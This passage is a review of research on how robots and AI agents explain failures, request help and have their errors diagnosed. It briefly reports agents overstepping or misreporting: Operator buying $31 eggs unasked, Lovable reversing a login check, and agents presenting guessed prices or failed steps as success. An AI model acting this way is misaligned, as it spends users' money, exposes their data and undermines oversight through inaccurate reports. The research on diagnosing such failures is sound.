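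Messages with context again helped people choose the right cause more often, whether or not they also included history. Messages without context seemed to make people's answers slightly worse, but this effect was not significant.

Robb and colleagues conclude that history increases trust and confidence and helps people keep an accurate mental model, but only if the message also includes context. But in their results, history without context also made people significantly more confident, even though their answers were no more accurate. In one case, where the robot had a low battery, the message with history but no context described how the robot had set off, slowed down and stopped, which anyone who had watched the video already knew. People may mistake a longer account of what happened for an explanation of why it happened.

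Trust was highest with the full message, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the control message and the failed action alone. As in the earlier study, there is no clear evidence that history adds much when the message already includes the context. It is also unclear whether higher trust was a good outcome, because participants had just watched the robot fail five times.

### Helping a real robot

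Dealing with a robot's failure in person is harder than identifying its cause on a screen. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), 55 people who had never physically worked with a robot filled a shelf together with a real one. The robot sometimes failed to pick up, carry or place an object, and then asked for help.

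The shortest message gave only the failed action and a brief request, such as "Place it for me". The medium message added the cause, and the full message also added the last completed action. In the first round, everyone who heard the shortest or the full message dealt successfully with objects the robot could not pick up. They could see the problem, and the robot asked them to hand it the object.

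Placing was much harder. Only 18% of people succeeded with the shortest message, compared with 61% with the full one. The robot was trying to reach a lower shelf that was too far away, and the researchers think some people put the object on the upper shelf because they did not realise this.

The longer explanation may not have caused this improvement by itself, because the request also changed. In the full version, the robot asked people to put the object on the part of the shelf it could not reach, so they learned where the object should go. The experiment cannot separate the effect of knowing the cause from the effect of a better instruction, so designers should probably improve both the explanation and the instruction.

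Adding information did not always help. When an object was too heavy for the robot to carry, 82% of people succeeded with the shortest message, 55% with the medium one and 97% with the full one. Only 11 people heard the medium message, so its lower rate may be partly chance, but the result is still a reason not to assume that each extra fact improves a message.

People given the fuller messages were not significantly more satisfied with the explanations, even though many more of them put the object in the right place. A company that tested these messages with a satisfaction survey could have concluded that the shortest message was good enough.

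### What people prefer after a failure

Trust ratings can mislead designers in a similar way. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people worked on puzzles with a robot that sometimes froze for 15 seconds, misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up because it had not fully closed its gripper. After a failure, the robot carried on in silence, apologised vaguely that something might have gone wrong, or named the problem and apologised. When it named the problem, it also corrected misplaced pieces and failed grasps itself.

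After a wrong placement or a failed grasp, people trusted the robot more if it acknowledged the failure than if it stayed silent. But they did not trust it significantly more after a specific message than after a vague apology, even when the specific message included the repair. In the vague apology, the robot also asked people to fix anything that needed fixing, which may have been enough when the misplaced piece was lying in front of them. That request would be much less useful for a fault inside the machine.

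When the system was silent, some people were unsure of their role, and one participant recalled being "very lost and unsure whether to help or not". Acknowledging the 15-second freeze made no significant difference, and some participants had thought the pause was ordinary processing time. A system may not need to explain a short pause that requires nothing from the user, but it should still show that it is working.

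Completing the task also seems to restore confidence. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched videos of a robot and then chose whether to bet $2 on its success or on a fair coin. For every type of failure in the study, a success straight after a failure had the same effect on their judgement as a success with no failure before it. If people respond the same way outside an experiment, a message that leads to a quick repair may restore more trust than an apology.

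People in the middle of a task may care less about the cause of a failure than about what to do next. *RFM-HRI* (Batra, Pioldi and colleagues, 2026) studied a robotic crash cart, a hospital trolley for emergency supplies. The cart used speech and lights to direct people to the right drawer. The 41 participants included 12 healthcare professionals. An operator stood next to the cart and appeared only to supervise it, but secretly made it give incomplete instructions, respond late, indicate the wrong drawer or fail to understand a request.

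Participants then selected what they would have liked the cart to do. Among the spoken responses, they most often chose a request to repeat or clarify something (74 mentions), followed by an admission and correction of the mistake (59), a specific instruction about the drawer or item (45), and an explanation of what the cart was doing (42). Participants stated these preferences without trying each response to see which got them to the right drawer fastest.

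Preferences may also change with repetition. Confusion was the main emotion for 45% of participants in the first trial and became less common afterward, while frustration increased and peaked in the fourth. Someone who has heard the full explanation three times may want only the part that is new. Khanna and colleagues shortened the messages over successive rounds, and people who heard the full version first did about as well with the short one as people who kept hearing the full version. With 11 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

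### Speech, text, gesture and projection

We cannot tell from the crash cart study's figures which form people like best. Of all the responses people mentioned, 64% were verbal, which suggests a preference for speech, but the survey for the first 102 of the 214 trials offered only verbal options. The paper's counts of nonverbal choices also disagree, with ten in one table and 219 in another.

Khanna and colleagues provide better evidence about gesture. When their robot failed, it shook its head and moved its arm, for example to lower an object that was too heavy. They added these movements because people in pilot tests had trouble understanding the failures, particularly with short messages. But the movements were not enough by themselves. One group heard shorter explanations each round until the fourth, when they got only gestures. Their success at placing objects then fell significantly,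 despite three rounds of practice. A gesture can show that something is wrong and roughly where, but it can't easily convey a detail such as "the lower shelf".

Speech can reach someone who is looking elsewhere or has their hands full. It works poorly in a noisy warehouse, for a deaf user, or for anyone who arrives after the robot has finished talking. Text stays available and is easy to translate or send to a technician, but the person has to notice the screen.

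Projection could show a location more precisely than either. A robot that projected a bright outline onto the lower shelf might have prevented many of the placing errors. It would still need words to explain that the shelf was out of reach, and the outline might be invisible in sunlight. None of these experiments tested projection, so this is only a suggestion.

Combining forms of explanation makes sense when each does a different job. For example, a stopped delivery robot could say aloud that it needs help, light up the blocked wheel and show the full explanation on its screen. *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI* (2025) describes a system that lets people move between four levels of detail by talking to the robot. It was only a feasibility study, but the approach would suit a household in which one person wants to know why a cleaning robot stopped and another only wants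 it to finish the floor.

### Generating the explanation automatically

A designer can write these messages by hand if there are six possible causes, but not if there are thousands. Das and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to write the full message, including context and history. Its input included the names of nearby objects, the distances between them, the robot's speed, and whether each action was active, complete or failed. One part of the network condensed the list of nearby objects into numbers. A second part combined these with the rest of the input and produced the explanation one word at a time.

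The researchers trained the network on 60 simulations in the kitchen and tested it on 12 in an office with different objects. On average, 81.81% of its explanations for the six causes matched the correct sentence exactly. A good paraphrase would count as wrong by this measure, but some of the errors were serious. The network sometimes confused an object that was too far away with one that was too close to others, and those problems need different solutions.

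In a second study, 41 people watched the office failures with generated explanations, handwritten ones or none. People identified causes significantly better with generated explanations than with none, and generated and handwritten explanations did not differ significantly. The advantage of generated explanations over none in choosing solutions was not quite significant.

This test probably overstated the generator's performance, because the researchers had trained ten versions of the network and picked the one that did best on the same 12 office simulations that participants then saw. The groups of 12 to 15 people were also too small to show that generated and handwritten messages are equally good.

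Language models have since made it easier to produce fluent explanations from a robot's logs, the records its software keeps of what it does. Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) tested in *HEXAR* whether such explanations are true. They put a home robot into 20 situations that might need explaining, such as a blocked route or a person who refused to help. By varying the task and the user's question, they obtained 180 explanations from each of three methods.

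| Method | Gave the true cause | Included something false | Gave the cause and nothing false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language model reads all the logs | 73% | 28% | 66% |
| Separate programs explain each part of the robot, and a language model combines their answers | 92% | 32% | 67% |
| Software selects one of these programs to answer | 97% | 7% | 93% |

The best method first checks whether the plan was invalid or one of its steps failed. If so, the program for that part of the robot writes the explanation. If nothing failed, a language model chooses a program based on the user's question. This keeps irrelevant information out of the answer. In one case, the robot could not move because it was plugged into its charger. The selected program gave this reason, but an answer combining the programs' explanations also reported a nonexistent error in the plan, and an untrained person would not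 easily know which part to believe.

The test used a small language model that can run on a home computer, so a current, larger model might handle all the logs at once much better. Three of the researchers judged the answers without knowing which method had produced them, and no users took part. Selecting a single program could also miss part of the cause when two parts of the robot fail together.

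However well a system writes, it can't explain the cause of a failure if that cause is missing from its data. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, simulated a robot arm that dropped objects because its grip was too weak, the object was too heavy or the surface was too slippery. A program trained on measurements from the wrist and gripper identified the cause 99% of the time. The best program trained on camera images did so 55% of the time, because none of these causes is visible in the simulated images.

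Pathak and Krishna also gave the images to six open models that can interpret both pictures and text. None did better than always guessing the most common cause, which would have been right 40% of the time. When given ten lines of text summarising the force measurements instead, four of the six beat that figure, scoring 46% to 54%. The test did not include the larger commercial models. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) also reports that a model working from images alone explained failures much less accurately than one with information from the robot's software.

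The models also did not reliably identify when they had too little information to determine the cause. For dropped objects, one model always chose "cannot be determined" when it was the last option listed, but almost never when it was the first. The models' stated confidence did not indicate whether their answers were correct.

When the system cannot establish the cause of a failure, giving the history without the context is risky, because such messages made people more confident without making them more accurate. It is probably safer to admit that the cause is unknown and list the remaining possibilities: "I picked up the jar but dropped it. I can't tell whether it is too heavy or too slippery." A person who hears this can lift the jar to find out.

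## Recommending a repair and asking a bystander for help

Somebody who learns that a jar is too heavy for a robot still has to decide what to do. They could empty the jar, carry it themselves or tell the robot to grip harder. If the robot instead said "Please put the jar on the counter", they could help without knowing the cause. "The jar is too heavy" is a diagnosis suggestion, which some papers call feedback. "Put the jar on the counter" is an action recommendation, or feedforward.

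In the shelf-filling experiment by Khanna and colleagues, the fuller message changed both the explanation and the instruction, so it is unclear which one helped. Testing them separately matters because a small screen or a short spoken message may have room for only one.

### What is wrong or what to do

Banerjee, Gombolay and Chernova (2020), in *A Tale of Two Suggestions*, asked 200 people online to help a robot fetch a cup and take it to a couch. Most (166) dealt with a robot no more than three times a year. Participants thought they were controlling the robot remotely, but the website was playing recorded videos of a real one. At each step, they could mark what they thought was wrong from a list of 11 diagnoses, and then they chose one of 17 actions. Some options were decoys, such as restarting a working camera. Each person had up to 20 actions to solve one of four problems.

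| Problem | Fewest actions needed |
|---|---|
| The cup is not where the task description puts it | 3 |
| The robot is wrong about its own position, so it drives to the wrong places | 4 |
| A jug is hiding the cup | 4 |
| The task description gives the wrong place, a jug is hiding the cup and a bowl is on top of it | 7 |

One group of 20 people got no advice. The other nine groups saw three suggested actions, three suggested diagnoses or both, with stars to show how certain the system was. The advice was 80%, 90% or 100% accurate, depending on the group.

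| Compared with no advice | Actions only | Diagnoses only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | Large improvement | No clear effect | Large improvement |
| Choosing the best next action | Medium improvement | No clear effect | Medium improvement |
| Identifying what was wrong | No clear effect | Small improvement | Medium improvement |

All 20 people who got fully accurate action recommendations solved the problem. The lowest success rate was 60%, in the group whose diagnosis suggestions were 90% accurate. People who saw diagnoses understood the problem better, but this did not clearly help them solve it. Das and colleagues found much the same with messages that named the cause.

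The experiment may have favoured action recommendations. When the advice was accurate, the best possible action always had the most stars, and the other two suggestions were also actions the robot could carry out. But the list of diagnoses included random ones whenever fewer than three applied. A person could therefore succeed by following the top action every time, while a person given diagnoses still had some work to do.

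A robot that can always identify the best action and carry it out has little reason to ask anyone for help. Recommendations are more useful when the robot cannot do the repair itself, needs permission, or is unsure what to do. When it is unsure, some of its advice will be wrong.

*Enhancing Non-Expert User Interaction with Robots* (Darboven, Takamido and Ota) describes a simulated robot arm with an interface that recommends actions without a precise diagnosis. The interface searches the arm's error log for words such as "insufficient" and suggests a simple action, such as dragging the arm to a safe position or marking an obstacle on the screen. If the error persists and the software finds no match, the arm returns to a safe position.

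Four people with no programming experience solved 15 of 16 tasks with this interface. They solved none when they had to correct the robot's code instead, even with ChatGPT and unlimited time. Correcting code is a very weak baseline for them, and the interface also replaced coding with dragging and clicking, so the suggestions may explain only part of the improvement.

People seem to want both instructions and explanations. After the robotic crash cart failed in Batra and colleagues' study, participants asked for a specific instruction about as often as for an explanation. The study also counted 41 mentions of a guided reset, in which the cart would tell people, for example, to close the drawers and try again.

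### When some of the advice is wrong

People solved slightly fewer problems with advice that was 90% accurate than with advice that was 80% or 100% accurate. Banerjee and colleagues had expected people to solve more problems as the advice became more accurate. They think that people trusted the 90% system too much, whereas the 80% system's frequent mistakes presumably put people on their guard.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013) notes that this kind of complacency is plausible after a long run without failures. But nobody in this experiment had such a run before the first bad advice, which came at the second action in both the 80% and the 90% groups. The advice differed only from the fifth action, when the 80% groups got bad advice again, so anyone who finished in four actions had seen equally accurate advice in either group.

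The second mistake may have taught people in the 80% groups to be careful. If so, they should have followed the recommended actions less often, but Banerjee and colleagues found no significant effect of accuracy on how often people followed them. People did follow diagnosis suggestions more often when these were more accurate. With only 20 people in each group, the dip at 90% could also be partly due to chance. These results don't show that making a system's advice worse will help its users.

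The paper also claims that diagnoses probably protect people from bad action recommendations. In the graphs, the dip at 90% seems to be missing for people who saw both kinds of advice. However, the statistical analysis estimated the effect of accuracy for all kinds of advice together and did not test whether accuracy mattered less when people also saw a diagnosis, so the evidence is only suggestive. The diagnoses were wrong at exactly the same steps as the actions, so they could not have exposed a bad recommendation directly. The group with the lowest success rate was also shown diagnoses.

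*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* gives better evidence that wrong instructions are especially harmful. In its flight simulator experiment, 27 pilots flew approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a status display, which describes the situation, and nine had a command display, which gives instructions. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and wrong commands did more harm than wrong status information. The paper suggests that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

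This advice is harder to apply to people without training. A pilot who reads that there is ice on the tail knows roughly what to do, but a householder who reads that the boiler's water pressure is low may not. The pilots saw one kind of display or the other, so the experiment did not show whether adding a diagnosis to a command makes it safer.

An automated system should probably tell an untrained person what to do first, then give a reason they can check. A boiler could display "Open the grey tap under the boiler until the needle reaches the green zone. The water pressure is too low." Someone who finds the needle already in the green zone has good reason to leave the tap alone. They would not get this warning if the boiler displayed only the first sentence with a star beside it.

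### Deciding whether to ask

A robot that needs help from a bystander has to interrupt somebody, and the answer may not be worth the interruption. Pathak and Krishna calculate when it is. In their example, the correct repair costs 1 unit and a wrong one costs 11, because the robot has to undo it and start again. A question costs 3, for the person's attention. They assume that the person gives the right answer 80% of the time, a wrong one 5% of the time and an unhelpful one 15% of the time, in which case the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. If *p* is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are:

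*acting alone = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p*

*asking first = 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p*

The average costs of asking and acting alone are equal when *p* is about 0.59. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because asking costs 5.4 on average and acting alone costs 7.0. A robot that is right 80% of the time should act alone, because that costs 3.0 on average and asking costs 4.8. If the person is busier and a question costs 6, the robot should ask only when *p* is below 0.24, and if a question costs 10, it should never ask.

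The AI models that Pathak and Krishna tested instead asked about equally often even when the penalty for asking quadrupled. The models' stated confidence also did not indicate whether they were right, so Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on the robot's measured accuracy. Asking greatly raised the share of correct diagnoses, to between 70% and 81% in the cases where the models asked.

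However, the "person" was a program that knew the true cause and gave it 80% of the time. A real passer-by may not know whether a jar slipped because it was heavy or because the gripper was weak. If people gave the right answer only half the time and an unhelpful one 45% of the time, the same formula would give a threshold of about 0.36, so the robot that is right 40% of the time should no longer ask. The figure of 3 for a stranger's time is also an estimate, and the stranger may value that time differently.

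A robot can avoid part of this problem by asking a passer-by to do something rather than to diagnose the fault, since a person can, for example, move a jar without knowing why it fell.

### Choosing the words

The passer-by still has to know which jar the robot means. In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014) developed a way for a robot to choose its words based on how a listener would interpret them. Their robots assembled small IKEA tables, and something went wrong about every two minutes. Before and after each step, the software compared the room's actual state with the expected one. If a robot had tried to pick up a table leg but was not holding it, the software worked out what a person could do to fix this, such as handing over the leg.

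A program that understands language starts with words and works out which action they refer to. Inverse semantics does the opposite. It starts with the action the robot wants and searches for the words that are most likely to make the listener do it:

*best request = the words that maximise P(listener does the right action | words, scene)*

To estimate this probability, the software scores how well the words fit each possible interpretation. It adds up the scores of the interpretations in which the listener does the right thing and divides that sum by the total for all interpretations.

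Suppose the robot needs the white table leg that is on a black table, and another white leg is on the floor. The scores in this example are invented to show the calculation. "White leg" scores 0.9 for both legs, while "on the black table" scores 0.9 for the leg the robot needs and 0.1 for the one on the floor.

| Request | Fit to the right leg | Fit to the other leg | Chance of getting the right leg |
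|---|---|---|---|
| "Give me the white leg." | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 ÷ 1.8 = 50% |
| "Give me the white leg that is on the black table." | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.81 ÷ 0.90 = 90% |

A method that scores requests only by how well the words fit the intended leg would choose the short request, which scores 0.9, over the longer one, which scores 0.81. Extra words can never raise that score, so the method does not favor adding the detail that tells the two legs apart. The detail can raise the score only if the method also accounts for what else the listener might think the robot means.

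The researchers tested these methods online by showing people a picture of a scene with a request from the robot. People then chose which of five videos showed the requested action. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

| How the robot chose its request | Example | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed request | "Help me." | 21% |
| Template | "Please hand me part 2." | 47% |
| Fit to the scene | "Give me the white leg." | 52% |
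| Fit to the scene and a model of the listener | "Give me the white leg that is on the black table." | 64% |
| Wording written by the researchers | A sentence saying which leg to take and where to put it | 94% |

Modelling the listener improved results significantly, but the method still did much worse than the researchers' own wording. Many people confused "near the black table" with "under the black table", and the software could use only a few prepositions. The researchers had also tested their own sentences on people online until the sentences were clear. A company whose product needs only a few dozen requests could do the same, and would probably get better results than with an algorithm.

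Sixteen people then worked with the real robots after less than five minutes of instruction. Half of them heard only "Please help me", and the other half heard requests chosen with the listener model. The specific requests raised the share of error-free help from 57% to 78%. The share of problems solved within a minute rose from 70% to 80%, but this difference was not significant, probably because people who heard a vague request had time to try several things. One person who heard only the vague request complained that they couldn't even tell which robot had the problem.

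This test compared the method with the weakest alternative, and the researchers still had to step in 34 times to prevent damage or get the software out of an endless loop. Tellex and colleagues suggest that robots should send some requests to untrained people and others to technical support.

### Listeners who do not know the names

The robot's model of the listener assumes that everybody understands a request in the same way, but a visitor may not know what a technician knows, such as what a "lidar" is (a sensor that measures distances with laser light). *Temporal Spatial Inverse Semantics for Robots Communicating with Humans* later introduced a method that lets a robot refer to where an object was earlier. This could help somebody who was in the room at the time, but a person who has just walked in won't know which object the robot means.

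In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) measured how much such knowledge matters. In their online game, which had four tasks, 62 people wrote requests on a robot's behalf and 178 others tried to follow them. Some of the 178 had information that the rest did not, such as the names of the robot's parts.

| Task | What uninformed listeners lacked |
|---|---|
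| Drive a robot to a hidden goal | Which key moves the robot in which direction |
| Connect two robot parts | The names of the parts |
| Find an object in a building and pick it up | The names of rooms they had not yet entered |
| Find the right room and connect two parts there | The names of the rooms and parts |

Informed listeners succeeded in 76.2% of their attempts and uninformed ones in 47.9%. The paper calls the uninformed listeners "novices", but the term refers only to the information on their screens. They rated themselves slightly more familiar with robots than the informed listeners did. Most participants said they were at least moderately familiar with robots, so a real passer-by might do worse.

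The 28-percentage-point gap is probably too large, because the two groups did not receive the same mix of requests. For the 321 requests that went to both kinds of listener, the success rates were 76.9% and 60.1%, a gap of about 17 points. Most of the statistical checks supported a difference, but it was not quite significant when the researchers compared each listener's overall success rate.

The people who wrote the requests had seen, at least in the first three tasks, what their listeners might not know. They also took their time, typically spending about 21 minutes on six requests. Even so, some used names that an uninformed listener could not understand, which suggests that it is hard to ignore a word once you know it.

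The clearest example was the task of connecting two parts. The researchers had given them made-up names, such as "Vornak" and "Torvin", so that nobody could already know them.

| How the request identified the parts | Requests | Informed listeners who succeeded | Uninformed listeners who succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 19 | 88.9% | 7.3% |
| Name and visible description | 43 | 93.6% | 57.9% |
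| Visible description only | 43 | 85.7% | 68.8% |

A name identifies a part only to someone who already knows which part it refers to. The uninformed listeners saw no labels and could not discover the names by exploring, so when told to "connect the Vornak to the Torvin" they had to guess, with four attempts allowed. But they could check a colour or shape by looking. Exploring was more useful in the object-finding task, because a room's name appeared once a listener entered it. That task had the smallest gap between informed and uninformed listeners, and the difference was not significant.

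People chose how to describe the parts, so the better writers may have been more likely to describe what the parts looked like. This could explain some of the difference, but even a good writer probably couldn't make an unknown name work by itself. Descriptions can also fail, because "the grey cable" is no help when there are four grey cables, and colours are unreliable in the dark or for somebody who is colour-blind. In those cases the robot could give the part's position or light it up.

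Using the name alone gave the worst results for uninformed listeners and no advantage for informed ones. Whether to add the name to a description depends on who is likely to be nearby. If the rates in the table held elsewhere and nine out of ten listeners knew the parts, as in a repair workshop, adding the name would raise the success rate from about 84% to about 90%. On a street where only one in ten knew them, it would lower the rate from about 70% to about 61%. The name may distract people who don't recognise it, although the difference could also be due to chance or to the writers.

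### Requests written by language models

Ekpo and colleagues then had three language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) write one request each for eight scenes from the game. With these requests, 35 informed listeners succeeded 73.9% of the time and 35 uninformed listeners 57.5%.

The results do not show that either people or models write better requests, because the researchers collected the two sets of results separately, with different requests and a different group of listeners. Among uninformed listeners, the success rate was 57.5% for the models' requests and 47.9% for people's, and the models' rate was higher in each of the four tasks. But the human-written requests that went to both kinds of listener had a success rate of 60.1% among uninformed listeners, slightly higher than the models' rate. The gap between informed and uninformed listeners was also almost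 the same, at 16.4 points for the models' requests and 16.8 for those human-written requests.

The models wrote a single request for both kinds of listener, and the researchers did not test whether a model could adapt its wording when told who was listening. That would be useful to test because a robot often has some information about its listener. For example, a request sent to a technician's phone can use part names, but one shown on a screen in a shopping centre should not.

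An algorithm can also fail by choosing requests for an average listener. Ekpo and colleagues adapted the methods of Tellex and colleagues to pick one human-written request for each of the eight scenes. The method that considered only the scene picked requests that worked for informed listeners in seven scenes but for uninformed ones in only two. The method with a listener model had learned from both groups without information about who belonged to which. Its requests worked in five scenes for each group, so it did better than the first method for uninformed listeners but worse for informed ones. Eight scenes are too few to say which method is better, but the result shows why a single success rate for both groups combined can be misleading.

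A robot that does not know who is listening could instead estimate the chance of success for each kind of person and weight it by how likely that person is to be there:

*P(right action) = P(informed) × P(right action | words, scene, informed) + P(uninformed) × P(right action | words, scene, uninformed)*

Nobody has tested this approach on a robot that asks real passers-by for help. The approach would also need a minimum standard for how well uninformed listeners understand the request. Without one, a hospital robot might choose words that nurses understand but visitors don't.

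The listeners in the game could not ask questions, so the first request mattered more than it would in a conversation. In the furniture experiment, some people asked the robots what they meant, but the robots could not answer. A robot that can hold a conversation could start with a short request and add the colour or position of the part when somebody asks "Which one?" It would still need a good first request for people who are too hurried or embarrassed to ask.

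## Finding the failing step in an AI agent's work

A robot that needs a table leg stops and asks for it, so the person helping can see roughly where the problem is. But an AI agent often continues after a mistake and reports that it has finished. The user then has a wrong result and a long list of steps, any of which could be the cause.

### How agents carry mistakes forward

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) describes the loop in which an agent that uses websites works. A model reads the current screen. A language model then generates the next command, given the user's goal, and a controller carries it out by imitating a person's typing and clicking. This changes the screen, and the loop starts again.

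Each step builds on the ones before it, so an agent that misreads a date at the third step can go on to choose a hotel, fill in the form and pay for the wrong date. No error message appears because no later command fails. Wang and colleagues describe a case with much wider effects. Lovable, a product that builds apps for people who can't program, reversed a login check so that it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. The publishing process didn't catch the flaw, and more than 170 apps went out with it. One of them exposed 18,697 user records.

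Some surprises involve no misreading. Wang and colleagues also report that a journalist asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. In other cases, the request is incomplete. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that people often did not mention a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent going against it. Searching for the faulty step would then lead back to the request.

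### What first-time users ran into

Shome and colleagues first reviewed 102 products sold as AI agents to see what companies promise. The conference version, *Why Johnny can't use agents* (2026), counts 31 that operate other software, 33 that create things such as slides or websites, and 87 that gather and analyse information. Many do more than one.

The researchers then watched 31 people, none of whom had used an agent before. Each person did two of three tasks, with 20 minutes for each: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. They used Operator or Manus, a general-purpose agent that works on its own computer while the user watches.

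The researchers chose simple tasks, and people generally managed them. Average scores on a standard usability questionnaire ranged from 69.8 to 90.6 out of 100. The highest score was for making slides with Manus, yet almost nobody was willing to present the slides without editing them. The researchers grouped people's difficulties into five barriers.

| Barrier | What happened to one participant |
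|---|---|
| People could not predict what the agent would do or need | Operator asked for help signing in to Google Slides. The participant thought it wanted them to make the slides, and complained that it was "throwing the job back at me". |
| Agents expected trust before earning it | An agent planned a trip without asking whether the traveller wanted one bed or two. |
| Agents did not adapt to how people like to work | Removing one block of text from a slide seemed to take longer than making the seven other slides. |
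| Agents gave people too much to read | Manus's log contained entries such as "clicking element", and the participant couldn't tell whether this was a fault or just jargon. |
| Agents did not recognise their own limits | Operator could not get into a slide-making website but kept "circling". |

The last barrier made diagnosis especially hard. Fourteen of the 31 people encountered at least one operational error. Operator generally froze without a message, so many people did not realise that anything had failed. Others blamed the website, their own computer's security settings or themselves. They reworded their requests many times before the interviewer stepped in. Rewording makes sense if the agent has misunderstood, but it can't help if a website is blocking automated visitors, as the researchers suspected was happening.

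Newer agents have overtaken both products, and OpenAI has merged Operator into ChatGPT Agent. Freezing on a slide-making website is probably less common now. But a more capable model does not by itself make a log readable or supply the agent with preferences the user never mentioned. Of the 31 participants, 25 had at least a bachelor's degree and most used AI chatbots or similar tools daily, so they were not typical office workers. People with less experience might have struggled more.

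### Noticing that the result is wrong

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of whether people can spot an agent's errors, each with 12 participants. All the participants worked for a large technology company and had some familiarity with agents, so they should have had an advantage over untrained users.

The participants used Magentic-UI, a research system that shows the agent's plan, a description of each action and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a young visitor and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed.

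The researchers then tried shorter displays. People who saw a flowchart of the agent's steps caught 39% of wrong answers, while those who saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions caught 65%. The tasks differed between the displays, so their difficulty may explain part of the gap. But people who accepted wrong answers often said that the process looked reasonable, and flowcharts may encourage this mistake because a box labelled "find the ticket price" looks the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it.

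The final study added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full log, with links between them. Each person judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary log | Log with requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
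| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that accuracy rose slightly only because they rejected two fewer correct answers with the new one. Twelve people are too few to measure any of these effects precisely, but the rise in misplaced confidence is worrying. The researchers suggest that the green ticks beside requirements may have contributed to it. A requirement got a tick whenever it was recorded as met in the agent's log, even if the record was wrong.

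### Summaries that open from task to step

Developers face the same problem with longer logs, especially when one agent directs several others. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that organises such a log into three layers, so that a developer can start with the whole task and open only the parts that look suspicious.

| Layer | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Activity | Each plan the agents tried, why they replaced it, and which parts they completed, failed or never started |
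| Action | The operations within one part of a plan, with a short summary of each result |
| Operation | The full log, including the web pages the agents visited |

To produce the upper layers, the software prompts the agents to assess their own progress and explain changes of plan, then summarises the operations.

Twelve people who had developed multi-agent systems tested DiLLS on runs that had given wrong answers. In one run, the agents had to find a 2001 article and work out how many more questions its first table contained about dogs than about owners. Each participant had 20 minutes to diagnose one run with DiLLS and 20 minutes to diagnose another from a chronological log.

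Participants reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the plain log. Their confidence averaged 4.50 out of 5 with DiLLS and 3.42 with the log, and they found the work less demanding with DiLLS. The tool helped most with impractical plans and skipped steps. To notice a skipped step in an ordinary log, a developer has to compare the plan with events that may be many pages later.

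The researchers had no agreed list of correct answers, so these results do not show that the developers found the right causes. Of the failures reported for a run, 58% were identified by all three people who examined it with DiLLS, compared with 20% with the plain log. They may have agreed because they were right, or because the same summaries drew their attention to the same places. Nobody changed the agents afterwards to see whether a diagnosis led to a working repair.

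One developer's experience shows why the lower layers matter. After a change of plan, the agents again found the article's web address but still could not get the information from the article. The summary marked this as progress because it used the agents' own assessment. The developer found the mistake by opening the details.

### Checks that locate the step

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, try to find the failing step automatically. They define it as the first failure from which the agent does not recover. If an agent opens the wrong file, notices and opens the right one, the slip does not count. AgentRx needs the log of a failed run and descriptions of the tools the agent could use. It can also use a company's written rules. It works in four stages:

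1. Software converts the log into a standard format.
2. A language model writes checks based on the tools, the rules and what has happened so far in the run.
3. Software or a language model applies each check to the steps where it is relevant, and records any violation with the evidence for it.
4. A language model reads the run and the violations, then names the failing step and one of nine types of failure.

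In one run, a shop's agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a check that counted the options in the shop's data and compared the total with the agent's number. A check can also come from a rule. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* gives the example "Do not delete data without user confirmation".

The test set contained 170 failed runs in which people had marked the failing step by hand, which took 20 to 24 minutes per run. The most common type of failure, found in about 31% of the runs, was that the agent misread what a tool returned. The table compares AgentRx with a language model that read the same log without the extra checks.

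| Type of run | Runs | Median number of steps | Language model alone found the exact step | AgentRx found the exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop customer service | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Faults in cloud services | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Open-ended web and file tasks | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier collections | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The paper reports an average improvement of 75% over earlier work, but this compares AgentRx with a method designed for a different kind of log. AgentRx scored between 2 and 13 percentage points higher than the language model alone. These gains are slightly overstated, because each AgentRx figure comes from the version that did best on those runs. For the cloud faults, the best version used only a list of questions about types of failure, not the violations. These figures are for GPT-5, and a newer model might do better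 with or without the checks.

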